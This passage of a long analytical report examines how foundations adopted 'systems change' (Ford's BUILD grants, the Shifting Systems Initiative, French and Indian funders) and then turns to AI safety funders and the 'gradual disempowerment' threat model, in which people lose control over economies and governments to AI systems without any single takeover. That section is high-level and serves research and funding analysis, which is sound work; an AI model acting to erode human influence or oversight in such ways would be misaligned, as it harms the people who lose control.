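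The surveys may be unable to show whether BUILD's extra features make a large difference or none, because almost anyone who receives several million dollars will say that it helped. A good programme and a mediocre one would both score near 90 per cent.

The surveys also do not separate flexibility from size. Bisiaux and colleagues thought the freedom to choose mattered more than the amount, and some grantees with small grants agreed. But in the second evaluation, organisations that got more than 30 per cent of their budget from BUILD were more likely to report a large contribution to their mission.

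The best clue that flexibility itself matters is that BUILD seemed to help recipients more in the Global South, where flexible funding is scarcer. Three-quarters of recipients there said it helped them maintain continuity of leadership, compared with 40 per cent in the United States, and 67 per cent said it improved their governance, compared with 31 per cent. This isn't conclusive, because poorer organisations might also value any extra money more.

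A foundation could find out by giving 150 similar organisations $500,000 a year each for five years. One-third, chosen at random, would have to spend the money on an agreed project, another third could spend it freely, and the rest could spend it freely except for a share reserved for management. The grants would total $375 million, less than a fifth of what Ford committed to BUILD.

On present evidence, large flexible grants probably strengthen organisations, and a funder doesn't need a theory of systems to make such grants. It is much less certain that stronger organisations change laws or people's lives more often.

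### When a short grant is better

Ford's reluctant programme officers had a reasonable concern, because a restricted grant lets a funder check that its money went where the recipient promised, and a short one lets it stop giving. Neither Ford nor Scott can easily recover money from an organisation that turns out to be badly run. Benefits Data Trust, an American non-profit, received $25 million from Scott and Steve Ballmer between 2020 and 2022 and closed in 2024. Its collapse shows that large gifts don't guarantee survival, though a single case isn't enough to show that they are dangerous.

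Suppose a foundation supports ten groups at $500,000 a year for five years, and four of them achieve nothing. If the foundation can see this after two years, one-year grants let it move $6 million to better groups. But suppose short grants also lead to fundraising and staff departures that waste a fifth of the money going to the six good groups. That loses $3 million over five years, leaving a net gain of $3 million from short grants.

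They lose if the foundation isn't good at spotting failure. If it identifies only one of the four bad groups, it saves $1.5 million but still wastes the $3 million. Funders often don't act even when they have the figures, as the education coalitions that missed their targets found.

Restrictions also give funders less control than they appear to. If a charity already spends $100,000 of its own money on tenants' lawyers, a new $100,000 grant for lawyers lets it spend its own money on something else. The grant will be recorded as paying for lawyers, although the number of lawyers hasn't changed. A charity can do this only if it has other flexible income, so restrictions constrain the poorest organisations most.

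A funder can also let a recipient spend freely and still hold it to account for results by setting a written test partway through, like the one for the tenants' lawyers in the invented city. This brings back some uncertainty, but an organisation can plan around a known test much more easily than around an officer's unexplained decision. The end of each first grant was a natural point for Ford to apply such a test, but Dwyer-Voss and colleagues found that its officers had neither followed common criteria for renewals nor clearly documented why they renewed some organisations and not others.

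## Whether foundations changed how they fund

Ford changed its grant terms, but it is one of many thousands of foundations. Much of the evidence about the others comes from an evaluation of the Shifting Systems Initiative, a campaign that encourages funders to work together and to make longer, more adaptable grants. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that helps donors give, launched it in 2016, and the Skoll, Porticus, Ford and Chandler foundations paid for it. The initiative published reports and ran workshops, and by 2021 it had reached more than 400 funding institutions.

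Arranz, Beer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Shifting Systems Initiative*, examined how far philanthropy had taken up the idea of systems change and what the initiative had contributed. They spoke with 84 people between December 2022 and June 2023. Of their 37 interviews, ten were with the initiative's own funders, staff and task teams, ten with organisations it hoped to work with, fourteen with close observers of the field, and three with people who had attended its workshops. They also held group discussions with funders and charities from five countries and a round table with four critics of philanthropy.

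Most interviewees said there was a lot of talk about systems change but little action. Many foundations had adopted the language without a clear idea of what it meant in practice and without changing how they gave money. One foundation employee thought a lot of funders, including their employer, had "picked up the lingo of systems change" but didn't know how to apply it in their daily work.

This finding is fairly credible because it was unwelcome to the people who commissioned the evaluation. But the interviewees judged foundations by different standards. Some meant that grants were still short and restricted. Others thought that even unrestricted grants and pooled funds were too timid, and wanted foundations to give up power. Maria Alejandra Escalante of FRIDA, a fund for young feminist groups, said that funders still want some control over where the resources go, and asked how much power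 they were willing to give up. Someone using that standard could report little change even if every foundation switched to five-year unrestricted grants.

Arranz and colleagues found some exceptions. The Arturo Sesana Foundation brought a systems map to a workshop in 2019, realised that only its own staff had drawn it, and started again in 2020 with outsiders involved from the beginning. Its representative described a "180-degree change" in what the foundation supported and how it measured its impact. However, the initiative's reports and workshops mainly helped people who were already trying to change their foundations. Fewer than one in ten of the funders' staff who came to one event came to another. Ford's BUILD grants were not a result of the initiative, because Ford had already committed to them.

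Interviewees often said that boards were the obstacle. Staff came back from workshops convinced, then found that their board wanted the same kinds of results as before. Einarsson, McGinnis and Schneider (2012), in *Exploring the Talk-action Gap*, had reached a similar conclusion from interviews with nine foundations in three countries. They found that board members had the most influence over changes in grantmaking priorities, and that forces they call "imprinting" limited how far many foundations could change.

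Arranz and colleagues conclude that the gap between language and action comes from mental models, power and relationships, and that more tools won't close it. They recommend deeper learning for foundation leaders, but they have little evidence that such learning changes grants. A more promising suggestion from the round table is that funders commit to changing something in their own institution as a condition of taking part. If the commitment were specific, such as doubling the share of grants that last five years, anyone could later check whether the foundation had kept it.

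### Five countries

The group discussions included 34 people and organisations from Brazil, China, Colombia, India and Kenya, about seven per country. All had attended the initiative's workshops, so they probably knew more about systems change than most funders and charities in those countries.

| Country | Signs of change | What participants still found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Funders and charities worked together during the pandemic and carried on afterwards, partly to protect democracy | Nothing reported on the length or flexibility of grants |
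| China | Some organisations improved their reporting | No significant progress on core funding; many still thought grants shouldn't cover operating costs |
| Colombia | More foundations planned around systems and encouraged grantees to cooperate | Many funders, especially international ones, still made short project grants |
| India | More interest, tools and research | No significant effect on funding practices |
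| Kenya | Some longer and more flexible grants | Core funding, and money for grassroots and women-led groups |

Kenya was the only country where participants reported that grants were becoming longer and more flexible, and even there the signs were early. In Brazil and Colombia, funders mostly changed how they planned and cooperated, which may or may not lead to different grants.

The pandemic also makes it hard to say what the initiative achieved. Arranz and colleagues report that the pandemic sped up interest in systems change among foundations in Brazil and Colombia but pushed money towards short-term relief in India. A funder that relaxed its rules in 2020 may have done so because its grantees were in trouble, rather than because of what it had learned at a workshop the year before.

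Participants in India and China saw systems change as an idea foreign funders had brought in, and some in India called it neocolonial. Philanthropic networks in poorer countries were more likely to write about "community philanthropy" or "shifting power". Women's funds had worked for years with social movements on what others now call systems change. Counting uses of the phrase "systems change" would therefore miss some of the funders whose practice had changed most.

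### What relabelling costs

Arranz and colleagues identify three harms when a foundation changes only its vocabulary. One is that applicants have to rewrite their proposals to fit the new framework and gain nothing from it. If 100 charities each spend 20 hours rewriting, they lose 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, and the same happens when the foundation adopts its next framework.

The new language also makes the foundation less accountable. If a foundation in the invented city says it pays for shelter beds, anyone can ask how many people slept in them and where those people live now. Failure is much harder to define if the foundation says it is shifting the conditions that hold homelessness in place. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, then head of the Gates Foundation, told FSG's Mark Kramer in an interview for a 2017 Stanford Social Innovation Review article that funders who turned to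 systems change risked "losing the strong tether to accountability for results".

The third cost, which Arranz and colleagues consider perhaps the most important, is that groups attempting deeper change still struggle to raise money. Relabelling doesn't always cause this. If the city's foundation would have funded the shelter under any name, the tenants' lawyers lose nothing when it renames the grant. But they lose money if other funders see the new name, assume someone is already paying for systems change in housing, and give elsewhere. They also waste effort if the name leads them to apply for money that was never available to them.

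The initiative published case studies partly to attract money for the organisations they described. One interviewee said that a few people had got in touch after a case study came out, but that no funding followed. The evaluators found little evidence that the case studies had brought funding to other organisations, although they couldn't check funding patterns systematically.

### Fifteen French foundations

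In *Philanthropy for Systems Change* (2025), Arthur Gautier, a professor at ESSEC Business School, found a similar gap in France. He based the study on interviews with the leaders of 15 foundations, which gave away between about €100,000 and €50 million a year and whose founders included families and companies. The interviews followed up an online survey that the Fondation de France, a large foundation, ran with Ashoka in May 2021. More than 1,000 heads of French grantmaking organisations received the survey and 101 completed it.

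According to Fondation de France and Ashoka's *Philanthropie et changement systémique* (2021), 75 per cent of respondents thought philanthropy had a strategic role in supporting systems change, but only 20 per cent said it was central to their own strategy. These answers are compatible, since a person can think that philanthropy should support systems change without believing that every foundation should focus on it. Some respondents said that other projects deserved support, and others said that their organisation was too small for this work.

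The 20 per cent could also be too high. It represents about 20 funders, and people who care about systems change were probably more likely to fill in a survey about it. If nobody else among the thousand or so put systems change at the centre of their strategy, the true share would be about 2 per cent.

Half of the survey's respondents said they supported projects for at least three to five years, while 40 per cent said they didn't adjust a grant's amount or purpose as the project developed. La Fonda's *Les pics à gravir pour s'approprier les approches systémiques*, a digest of the survey and interviews, adds that wholly unrestricted grants were rare because foundations wanted to follow how recipients used the money.

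In the interviews, the average partnership lasted three years. Gautier and Spanu (2023), in *Vers une philanthropie de changement systémique en France*, call this short and poorly suited to long-term change. Yet a respondent who gave three-year grants could have ticked the survey's box for long-term support. The apparent gap between what foundations say and what they do therefore depends partly on how many years count as long-term.

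Gautier identifies six key obstacles to funding systems change. The earlier account by Gautier and Spanu describes several from the survey and interviews. Systems change is complex and abstract, and foundation staff lack the training and tools for it. Urgent needs compete for the same money. Some foundations are also under pressure to show quick, easily measured results. For corporate foundations, this pressure comes from employees, journalists and rating agencies. For foundations that raise money from the public, it comes from donors.

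In a 2026 summary of Gautier's study, Ajuonuma lists several practical difficulties. Foundations find unrestricted money hard to oversee, resist long commitments, struggle to report the "messy" results of this work and cooperate little with one another. According to La Fonda, some foundations that answer to shareholders or donors see other funders as competitors.

The study suggests education and more cooperation between funders as remedies. Training could help staff who don't know how to recognise a promising group. It would be much less help to the head of a corporate foundation who already understands systems change but has to show the parent company a success by the end of the year.

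This is also why Gautier expects independent foundations to do better than corporate and fundraising ones. Independent foundations live off an endowment from a single source, so they don't need to win next year's budget from anybody. The explanation is sensible, and Ford and the California Endowment both fit it. But the 15 foundations include only about five of each type, so Gautier rightly offers this as a proposition for others to test. Co-Impact is a partial exception, since it raises its money from other donors and still makes five-year grants. Those donors had joined a fund designed to give that way, which suggests that a foundation's promises to its donors matter, as well as whether it has donors.

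The study appeared in December 2025, but its interviews seem to date from 2021. Ashoka helped run the research while campaigning for the kind of funding under study, and Gautier belonged to the same coalition. These ties help explain why the study treats any departure from Ashoka's recommended practices as a shortcoming, though they don't make the foundations' answers false.

### Two dozen chief executives and no common model

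For the same 2017 article, Kramer interviewed the heads of nearly two dozen leading American foundations about how their strategies had changed over the previous five or ten years. They kept bringing up systems change, but no single model emerged. Kramer instead found five common practices:

- working with companies and government as well as charities
- building coalitions across sectors
- changing the public narrative about a problem
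- giving people with direct experience of the problem more say
- reorganising the foundation itself

Kramer acknowledged that none of these was new to philanthropy, though the executives said they were using them in new ways. Interviews of this kind can't show whether funding changed, because executives who changed only their foundation's vocabulary may give much the same account as those who changed its grants.

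Kramer wrote that systems-change foundations no longer test a small programme and hope to expand it later, but work from the start with companies and public agencies that already operate on a large scale. This claim could be checked against grant lists. One example in Stanford Social Innovation Review is the Annie E. Casey Foundation, whose consultants worked with more than 300 places to keep young people out of detention before trial. The average number held each day fell by 44 per cent, which is impressive even if falling youth crime explains part of it. But Casey began this work in the early 1990s, so it can't be evidence of a recent change in strategy.

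The lack of a common model of systems change makes relabelling easier. Arranz and colleagues found groups of funders with five different beliefs about how systems change happens. Some thought it came from funders cooperating, and others from mapping systems, expanding promising innovations, shifting power to disadvantaged people or changing the foundation itself. Most foundations already do at least one of these, so they can reasonably say they fund systems change.

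Consultants have little reason to clear this up. Arranz and colleagues point out that consultants write much of what foundations read on the subject and have "market incentives" to present their frameworks as unique or even proprietary. Gautier (2023), in *Le changement systémique, enjeu majeur pour la philanthropie au 21e siècle*, also notes that consultants have produced many versions of Meadows's leverage points. A firm that tested its old framework and found it no better than a rival's would have less to sell. Foundations could change this incentive by paying for such tests themselves.

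Some of the variety is useful, because a funder of village clinics and a funder of court cases may need different tools. But someone has to find out which tools help, and Arranz and colleagues report that the field has had trouble agreeing on a shared body of evidence about what works.

### Money that did move in India

In April 2026, Anurag Behar, chief executive of the Azim Premji Foundation, published a critical article, *The myth of systems change*, in India Development Review (IDR), an online magazine about Indian charities and their funders. Behar argues that "systems change" in India has come to mean working inside government, and that influential funders and intermediaries are steering large sums towards this work and away from groups that have spent decades in the same communities.

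If Behar is right, the idea changed funding decisions for the worse. This seems to conflict with the account of the Indian participants in the 2023 discussions, who saw no significant effect on funding practices. Both accounts could be right, since they are three years apart. A foundation can also move its money from village groups to advisers in a state capital while keeping the same short, restricted grants.

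Behar mainly objects that the new projects are too small for what they claim. In a typical pitch, a charity says it is changing a state's childcare system because it works with 17,000 anganwadis, the local centres that provide food and early education. The charity may have only a few dozen staff. With 36, each would be responsible for about 470 centres and would need nearly two years to visit them all at a rate of one per working day.

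A small team doesn't have to visit every centre, though. If it persuaded the state to pay for food on time, all 17,000 could benefit. But it is hard to tell whether anything changed in the centres themselves, and Behar complains that people now treat work with government as systems change without asking whether it changed anything. The early failures of Teaching at the Right Level in India's government schools support Behar's caution.

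IDR's *Systems change needs politicians*, a reply by someone with 31 years' experience in and around government, says many funders believe that changing a system from inside brings a higher return than supporting a few grassroots organisations. That is a reasonable bet if the chance of success is high enough, but the reply warns that the system "doesn't change that easily".

Behar also describes grantees relabelling their work. Leaders of community groups worry that their work looks dated, and some have decided to use the new language with funders "if this is what it takes for the work to survive". A foundation that reads their proposals will see systems change spreading, even if the groups' work has not changed.

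Behar, who heads a large foundation, has watched Indian charities for 30 years but gives no totals for the money that moved, and may hear mostly from people who share the foundation's outlook. Indian law requires large companies to spend 2 per cent of their profits on social causes and to report what they paid for. Researchers could test part of Behar's claim by sorting those projects into community work and government advisory work and checking whether the balance shifted.

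### What a count of grants would show

None of these studies counted the grants a group of foundations made before and after adopting the language of systems change. Interviewees tend to judge practice against how much foundations talk about systems change, so their accounts leave unclear how much practice changed. Suppose the share of grants lasting at least three years doubled from 10 to 20 per cent while mentions of systems change rose tenfold. People in the field would sincerely report far more talk than action, even though a tenth of all grants had shifted to longer terms.

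The French survey reports grant terms across many funders, but only for 2021, so it can't show a trend. Ford's figures for general support do show a trend, but foundations with a success to report are more likely to publish such figures than those whose grants stayed the same.

Researchers could roughly track changes in how US private foundations fund by using their public tax returns, which list each grant's recipient, amount and purpose, and separately list grants approved for future payment. Foundations don't have to report there whether a grant is restricted or how long it lasts, but a growing share of grants marked "general support" would suggest fewer restrictions, and larger future commitments relative to current payments would suggest longer grants. This method would miss a charity that gets a new one-year grant every year for a decade, and whose funding may be fairly secure.

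Critics at the evaluation's round table thought philanthropy's "obsession with measurement" hindered deeper change. They objected mainly to indicators that funders impose on grantees. Counting grant terms puts no burden on grantees, because it measures what the funder does.

### Does the language come first?

A defender of the initiative could say that people have to talk about an idea before they act on it. Rob Ricigliano of the Omidyar Group told Arranz and colleagues that the initiative's reports had made it safer for staff to propose new ways of working. Once outsiders and grantees were recommending the same things, he said, "it became a risk not to do it". He saw changes inside organisations that matched most of the recommendations, but couldn't trace them directly to the reports.

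Some delay is inevitable. A foundation that makes only three-year grants, a third of which end each year, needs three years to move them all to new terms, and it has to persuade its board first. Arranz and colleagues dated the sharp rise in interest to the four or five years before 2023, so some foundations had barely had time to change, and the French interviews were earlier still. Lack of time is a reasonable defence for both studies, but it gets weaker every year. NPC's *Funding for systems change* (2026) reports that more and more funders are turning to systems change and that short, restricted grants have often undermined it. It doesn't report how many of these funders have stopped making such grants.

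IVAR, a research charity, studied Propel, a collaboration between London funders, and found that members became more willing to make long, flexible grants. The Greater London Authority could offer only two years of money because of political and budget cycles, so City Bridge Foundation and The National Lottery Community Fund paid for a third. Recipients still faced such different terms that IVAR compared the system to a "funder lottery". The extra year did change the funding, but it was a way around a partner's budget limits and may owe little to a theory of systems.

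The California Endowment's history fits the defence less well, because its strongest systems-change language came after its grants had shifted. Some funders, such as MacKenzie Scott, have changed their practice without using the language, and others have given it up. Cassie Robinson, who works with two large British foundations, told the evaluators that the term had come to mean too many things and now seemed "quite hollow".

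Researchers could test the defence that talk leads to action by comparing 40 foundations that first put systems change in their strategies between 2016 and 2020 with 40 similar ones that didn't. They would measure the share of money in grants of three years or more for five years before and after. Suppose the share rose from 20 to 35 per cent among the adopters and from 20 to 33 per cent among the rest. At most two points of the adopters' 15-point rise could then be attributed to the new language. If the rest had stayed at 20 per cent, the defence would be much stronger.

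## AI safety funders and structural risk

Many of the foundations that tried to adopt systems change already had long-established programmes and habits. AI safety funders are newer and growing much faster, so a framework they adopt now could affect how a great deal of money is spent. Most AI safety work deals with people misusing AI or with AI systems suddenly escaping human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without either.

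### Losing influence without a takeover

Suppose one of two rival banks lets AI systems approve loans without a human check, which makes its lending faster and cheaper. The other bank has to do the same or lose its customers. Neither bank's managers wanted to remove people from lending, but they did it because of competition. This risk is structural because it comes from incentives, so replacing the managers or fixing a fault in the software wouldn't remove it.

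Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. People influence economies and governments deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, much of that money would go elsewhere, and companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want.

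The argument is most concrete about governments. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. "Rentier states", which depend on oil revenue, have less reason to do so and can act more independently of their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect to oil revenue. They also point out that police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, a check on governments that automated forces would weaken.

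These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for rules that favour it, which makes them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and might end in human extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such a loss of control as involving many actors and no single defining event. A funder therefore has no single laboratory to watch or obvious moment to act.

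Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only reinforcing loops. In it, people lose influence but don't organise or fight back in ways that change the outcome. The objection is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether governments could restrain companies. They argue that this remedy can shift the burden. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. But they don't estimate the strength of any loop, so their argument shows that people could lose influence, but not how likely this is or how fast it would happen.

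AI systems that do what people want might also help to solve the problem. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, lists this among the reasons to doubt that the risk is pressing. A president with an honest AI adviser could see power slipping away and act. The best reply is that two competing banks might both know where things were heading, and neither dare to stop first. If the owners of AI did keep control, a few people could still end up with nearly all the power, and funders would need to make different grants to address that danger.

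Matthew Barnett, replying online to Kulveit, suggested that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, whose lives matter, and nobody yet knows whether AI systems can feel pleasure or suffer.

The most awkward objection for a funder is vagueness. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios, and thought working directly on the argument's assumptions might be better than trying something "systemic". Kulveit and colleagues themselves write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

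### Who pays for this work

The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in grants across all causes in 2025. Technical AI safety, research on making AI systems behave as intended, received $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. The letter has no figure for structural risk.

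*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure leaves out unpublished grants and includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general, so it could be too low or too high. In March, Coefficient warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because it would put longer-term growth first if it had to choose.

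Some of Coefficient's funding comes close to addressing the problem. In 2026 it invited proposals on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, and expected to spend $10 million to $30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). One suggested project, listed in Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), would help emerging economies withstand AI's disruption of jobs. That could protect people's incomes, but it wouldn't give a government a new reason to need its citizens. In January 2026 Coefficient closed a separate call for AI governance proposals so that staff could spend more time finding critical gaps themselves, according to a copy of the notice on Granted AI.

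The clearest grants for this work come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, including $706,000 for ACS Research, the group in Prague that led the work on gradual disempowerment. Four other organisations whose work comes close to the subject were due to receive $755,000 between them:

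- the Effective Institutions Project ($378,000)
- the AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000)
- Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI ($103,000)
- the Odyssean Institute ($79,000)

The five grants total about $1.46 million, which is 4 per cent of the round and less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient spent on technical safety. This is a rough estimate, because these groups also do other work and some of SFF's other grantees may do some work on the problem. Nearly half the money is in pledges that Tallinn pays only if other donors also give.

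The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000 and totaling just under $35 million. EA Funds is closing it and opening a Transformative AI Fund, which will start with about $1 million and make most of its grants under $150,000. The new fund will cover "post-AGI governance", meaning how to run a world in which AI can do nearly all intellectual work, and gradual disempowerment would fit there.

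A much larger sum comes from outside the AI safety field. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* announced a five-year coalition of ten foundations that support work on labour, democracy, education, security and the arts. By May 2026 the coalition had awarded $8 million from its pooled fund to its first group of organisations and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for TechEquity, which presses technology companies to spread prosperity widely, and $3 million for the AI Civics project. Much of this work concerns incentives and institutions, but a count of grants that mention gradual disempowerment would not include it.

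### How these funders choose

Coefficient picks its fields by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and says in Stanford Social Innovation Review that it has used this framework from its earliest days. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already go to it, on the theory that the first people to work on a problem take the easiest gains. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. 80,000 Hours measures tractability by the share of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources devoted to it, which might be 10 per cent or more for an easy problem and 1 per cent for a hard one.

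Suppose, using invented figures, that solving technical AI safety would be worth 1,000 points and that funders spend $200 million a year on it. If doubling that spending would solve 10 per cent of the problem, the extra money buys 100 points, or 0.5 points per million dollars. Suppose also that solving structural risk would be worth 400 points, that funders spend $4 million a year on it, and that doubling that spending would solve 1 per cent of it. The extra $4 million then buys 4 points, or 1 point per million, so structural risk is the better use of extra money even though it is the smaller and harder problem. It becomes the worse use if doubling would solve only 0.3 per cent, and nobody can estimate the effect reliably enough to distinguish the two cases.

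80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens on many other risks. However, neglect doesn't always make the next dollar more useful. *Against neglectedness* points to problems that yield almost all their value when the work is complete. Limits on AI in government could be one of these, since Kulveit and colleagues think they would do much less good if only some countries adopted them, because those countries could fall behind the rest. The first few million dollars spent on them might then achieve almost nothing.

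Coefficient's letter describes a "marginalist" approach to dividing money between and within fields. If the next dollar would do more good in one field than in another, Coefficient should move money there until an extra dollar would do equal good in both.

SFF has turned a similar idea into software. For each application, its recommenders estimate how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. A recommender might value the first $100,000 for a small group very highly, because it pays the founder, and the next $400,000 much less. Tallinn sets how much he defers to each recommender. The software then proposes grants, which he can adjust.

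The result depends heavily on who the recommenders are. SFF has a Main Track and two smaller tracks, for fairness and freedom. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that SFF created the smaller tracks in 2024 because it thought a bipartisan consensus could under-represent both values. The three Freedom Track recommenders accounted for $689,000 of the $706,000 for ACS Research. The Fairness Track gave ACS Research nothing, although one of the track's recommenders, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, had argued that smaller AI harms could accumulate into a catastrophe. With different people on the Freedom Track, ACS Research might have received very little, though other recommenders might have recommended more for it.

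The tracks' names are also a poor guide to what the money funds. Freedom Track recommenders accounted for about $14 million in 2025, far above the $2 million to $4 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected. But recommenders could judge applications from any track, and only $1.11 million went to applications aimed at freedom alone, while $10.71 million went to applications aimed at both freedom and fairness. Reporting the whole $14 million as spending on freedom would be relabelling. For 2026, SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million and again set aside $2 million to $4 million for each of the two smaller tracks.

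None of these methods comes from Meadows or FSG. Coefficient, SFF and EA Funds don't mention leverage points, the six conditions or maps of feedback loops when they explain how they choose what to fund. Coefficient also says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. The Humanity AI foundations organise their work by field, which is how foundations have long divided their budgets.

The AI safety funders' methods are better than the triangle for comparing options, because they take into account how large a problem is, how much a grant would achieve and who else is paying. But they are worse at showing what causes what, so funders can't tell from a research group's high score whether its work would weaken a reinforcing loop or only describe one.

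A map could fill that gap, but it could also make a dominant funder overconfident. In its letter, Coefficient warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Coefficient also wants its staff to take full responsibility for large problems, which makes the trap harder to avoid.

### The six conditions for a government that needs people less

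Suppose a funder's staff use FSG's exercise to ask what could lead a government to need its citizens less once AI does most of the work. Most of the entries below follow from the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

| Condition | What could make a government need its citizens less |
|---|---|
| Policies | Tax revenue shifts from wages to AI profits, and no law limits which decisions officials may automate |
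| Practices | Officials let AI systems draft laws and decide cases, then approve the results |
| Resource flows | A few AI companies pay most of the tax, while most citizens live on payments from the state |
| Relationships and connections | Ministries talk to AI suppliers more than to unions, councils or the public |
| Power dynamics | Strikes and refusals to obey orders lose their force when machines do the work and the policing |
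| Mental models | People assume that a government that runs smoothly and holds elections must still answer to them |

The table describes the problem fairly well, and could help an economist who had thought only about taxes to consider the police too. But almost any applicant could claim to fit it, since a tax lawyer, a trade union and a film-maker could each point to a row and say that their project changes a condition.

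As in the invented city, the exercise doesn't help the funder choose between them, and anyone who went by the triangle would pick the film-maker. The table also doesn't show large differences in timing. Tax revenue might take decades to shift, while within months officials could start approving AI drafts without reading them.

The missing feedback loops matter even more here than they did for homelessness. State payments would protect people who can't earn a living, so a funder might well want to support such payments. The table lists the payments once, under resource flows, with no arrow to show that relieving poverty this way may worsen the loss of power.

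### Two grants with figures attached

Suppose an AI safety funder has $2 million and two applicants from the same country. A group of lawyers wants to add a clause to a pending bill so that anyone who loses a state benefit can have a human official reconsider the decision. A group of film-makers wants to campaign to persuade the public that humans should keep a say in all government decisions. If the campaign worked, public pressure would lead every agency to offer the same right.

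| | Lawyers | Film-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| People who gain the right if the project succeeds | 5 million | 20 million |
| Chance of success with the grant | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that it happens anyway | 10% | 3% |
| Expected gain from the grant | 1 million people | 400,000 people |
| Cost per person | $2 | $5 |
| Early sign | A legislator proposes the clause | Support for human review rises 5 points more in towns that see the film than in similar towns |
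| Date to stop if the sign is missing | 30 September 2027 | 30 September 2027 |

The grant to the lawyers adds 20 percentage points to the chance of reaching 5 million people, an expected gain of 1 million people. The film adds 2 points to the chance of reaching 20 million, an expected gain of 400,000. On these figures the grant to the lawyers is the better choice, although their clause is only a policy.

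The row on what would happen anyway could reverse the answer. Suppose a large trade union is already lobbying for the clause, which gives the clause a 25 per cent chance without the grant. The lawyers would then add only 5 percentage points, or 250,000 people, and the film would be the better choice. Calling the union could therefore be more useful than spending an afternoon on the triangle.

The stopping date also saves money. Suppose the funder pays half of the $2 million grant at the start, and there is an even chance that no legislator proposes the clause by September 2027. If missing that date reliably means the clause has failed, the funder can keep the second $1 million. The grant then costs $1.5 million on average, or $1.50 for each person who gains the right.

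The comparison still measures only one step towards the goal. Officials with four minutes per case might approve nearly all the machine's decisions, and the right would then have little effect. The funder could also track how often officials overturn a decision, although a low figure could mean that the machine is usually right. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI's influence will mostly be "stopgaps", because people have an incentive to get round any rule that costs them money.

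The comparison also doesn't show whether either grant is better than one for technical safety research, which wouldn't give anyone a right of appeal. To judge that, a funder would have to guess how much each grant would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and those guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A funder may do better to set a budget for structural risk first and compare grants within it.

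### Lessons from the older foundations

Garfield's map of the Midwest's coal problem had a good chance of changing grants because the foundation had already promised money to strategies that drew on it. Before paying for a map of how people lose influence, an AI safety funder could similarly write down the decision the map should settle, such as how to divide $10 million between limits on automated government and ways to measure human influence. The funder doesn't need the map if its staff can't name a decision that might change.

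They should also record what they would otherwise have funded. The California Endowment's earlier plans are known, which is the only reason we can tell that residents changed its policy on school discipline. SFF could go further, because its software is designed to simulate what would happen if Tallinn deferred to different people. Rerunning the 2025 round without the Freedom Track would show roughly which groups gained from the track and which lost. Coefficient could get some of the same benefit by asking its programme officers to name, in every grant write-up, the next-best use of the money.

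The American health insurance subsidies had an end date, which helped their opponents. That is a good reason to fund work on dull rules like this one. Lawyers could also use end dates to protect citizens. If a law let an agency automate its decisions for only three years, anyone who wanted to continue the automation would have to win another vote.

Numbers are also worth some funding, even though Meadows ranked them last among her leverage points. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of laws. These figures could show whether people are losing influence, which is still in dispute. They would do little good without an agreed response, as the school coalitions found when they missed their published targets.

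Funders also need evaluations that they don't control. Hilton's evaluators used indicators that the foundation's staff had approved, and Ford cut short its second evaluation of BUILD shortly before a change of president. This problem is harder in AI safety because so much of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that a single programme officer's decision can virtually determine whether a grantee survives. An evaluator who hopes for Coefficient's money has a reason to judge its work favourably. Even 80,000 Hours, whose rankings of problems guide many people in the field, discloses that Coefficient is its largest funder.

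Coefficient could promise about $1.6 million a year, one per cent of its 2025 spending on technical safety, to a panel that other funders appoint, and agree in advance that the panel will publish whatever it finds. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on its new fund, which is more than many foundations publish, but its own staff will write them.

### Where the older cases are a poor guide

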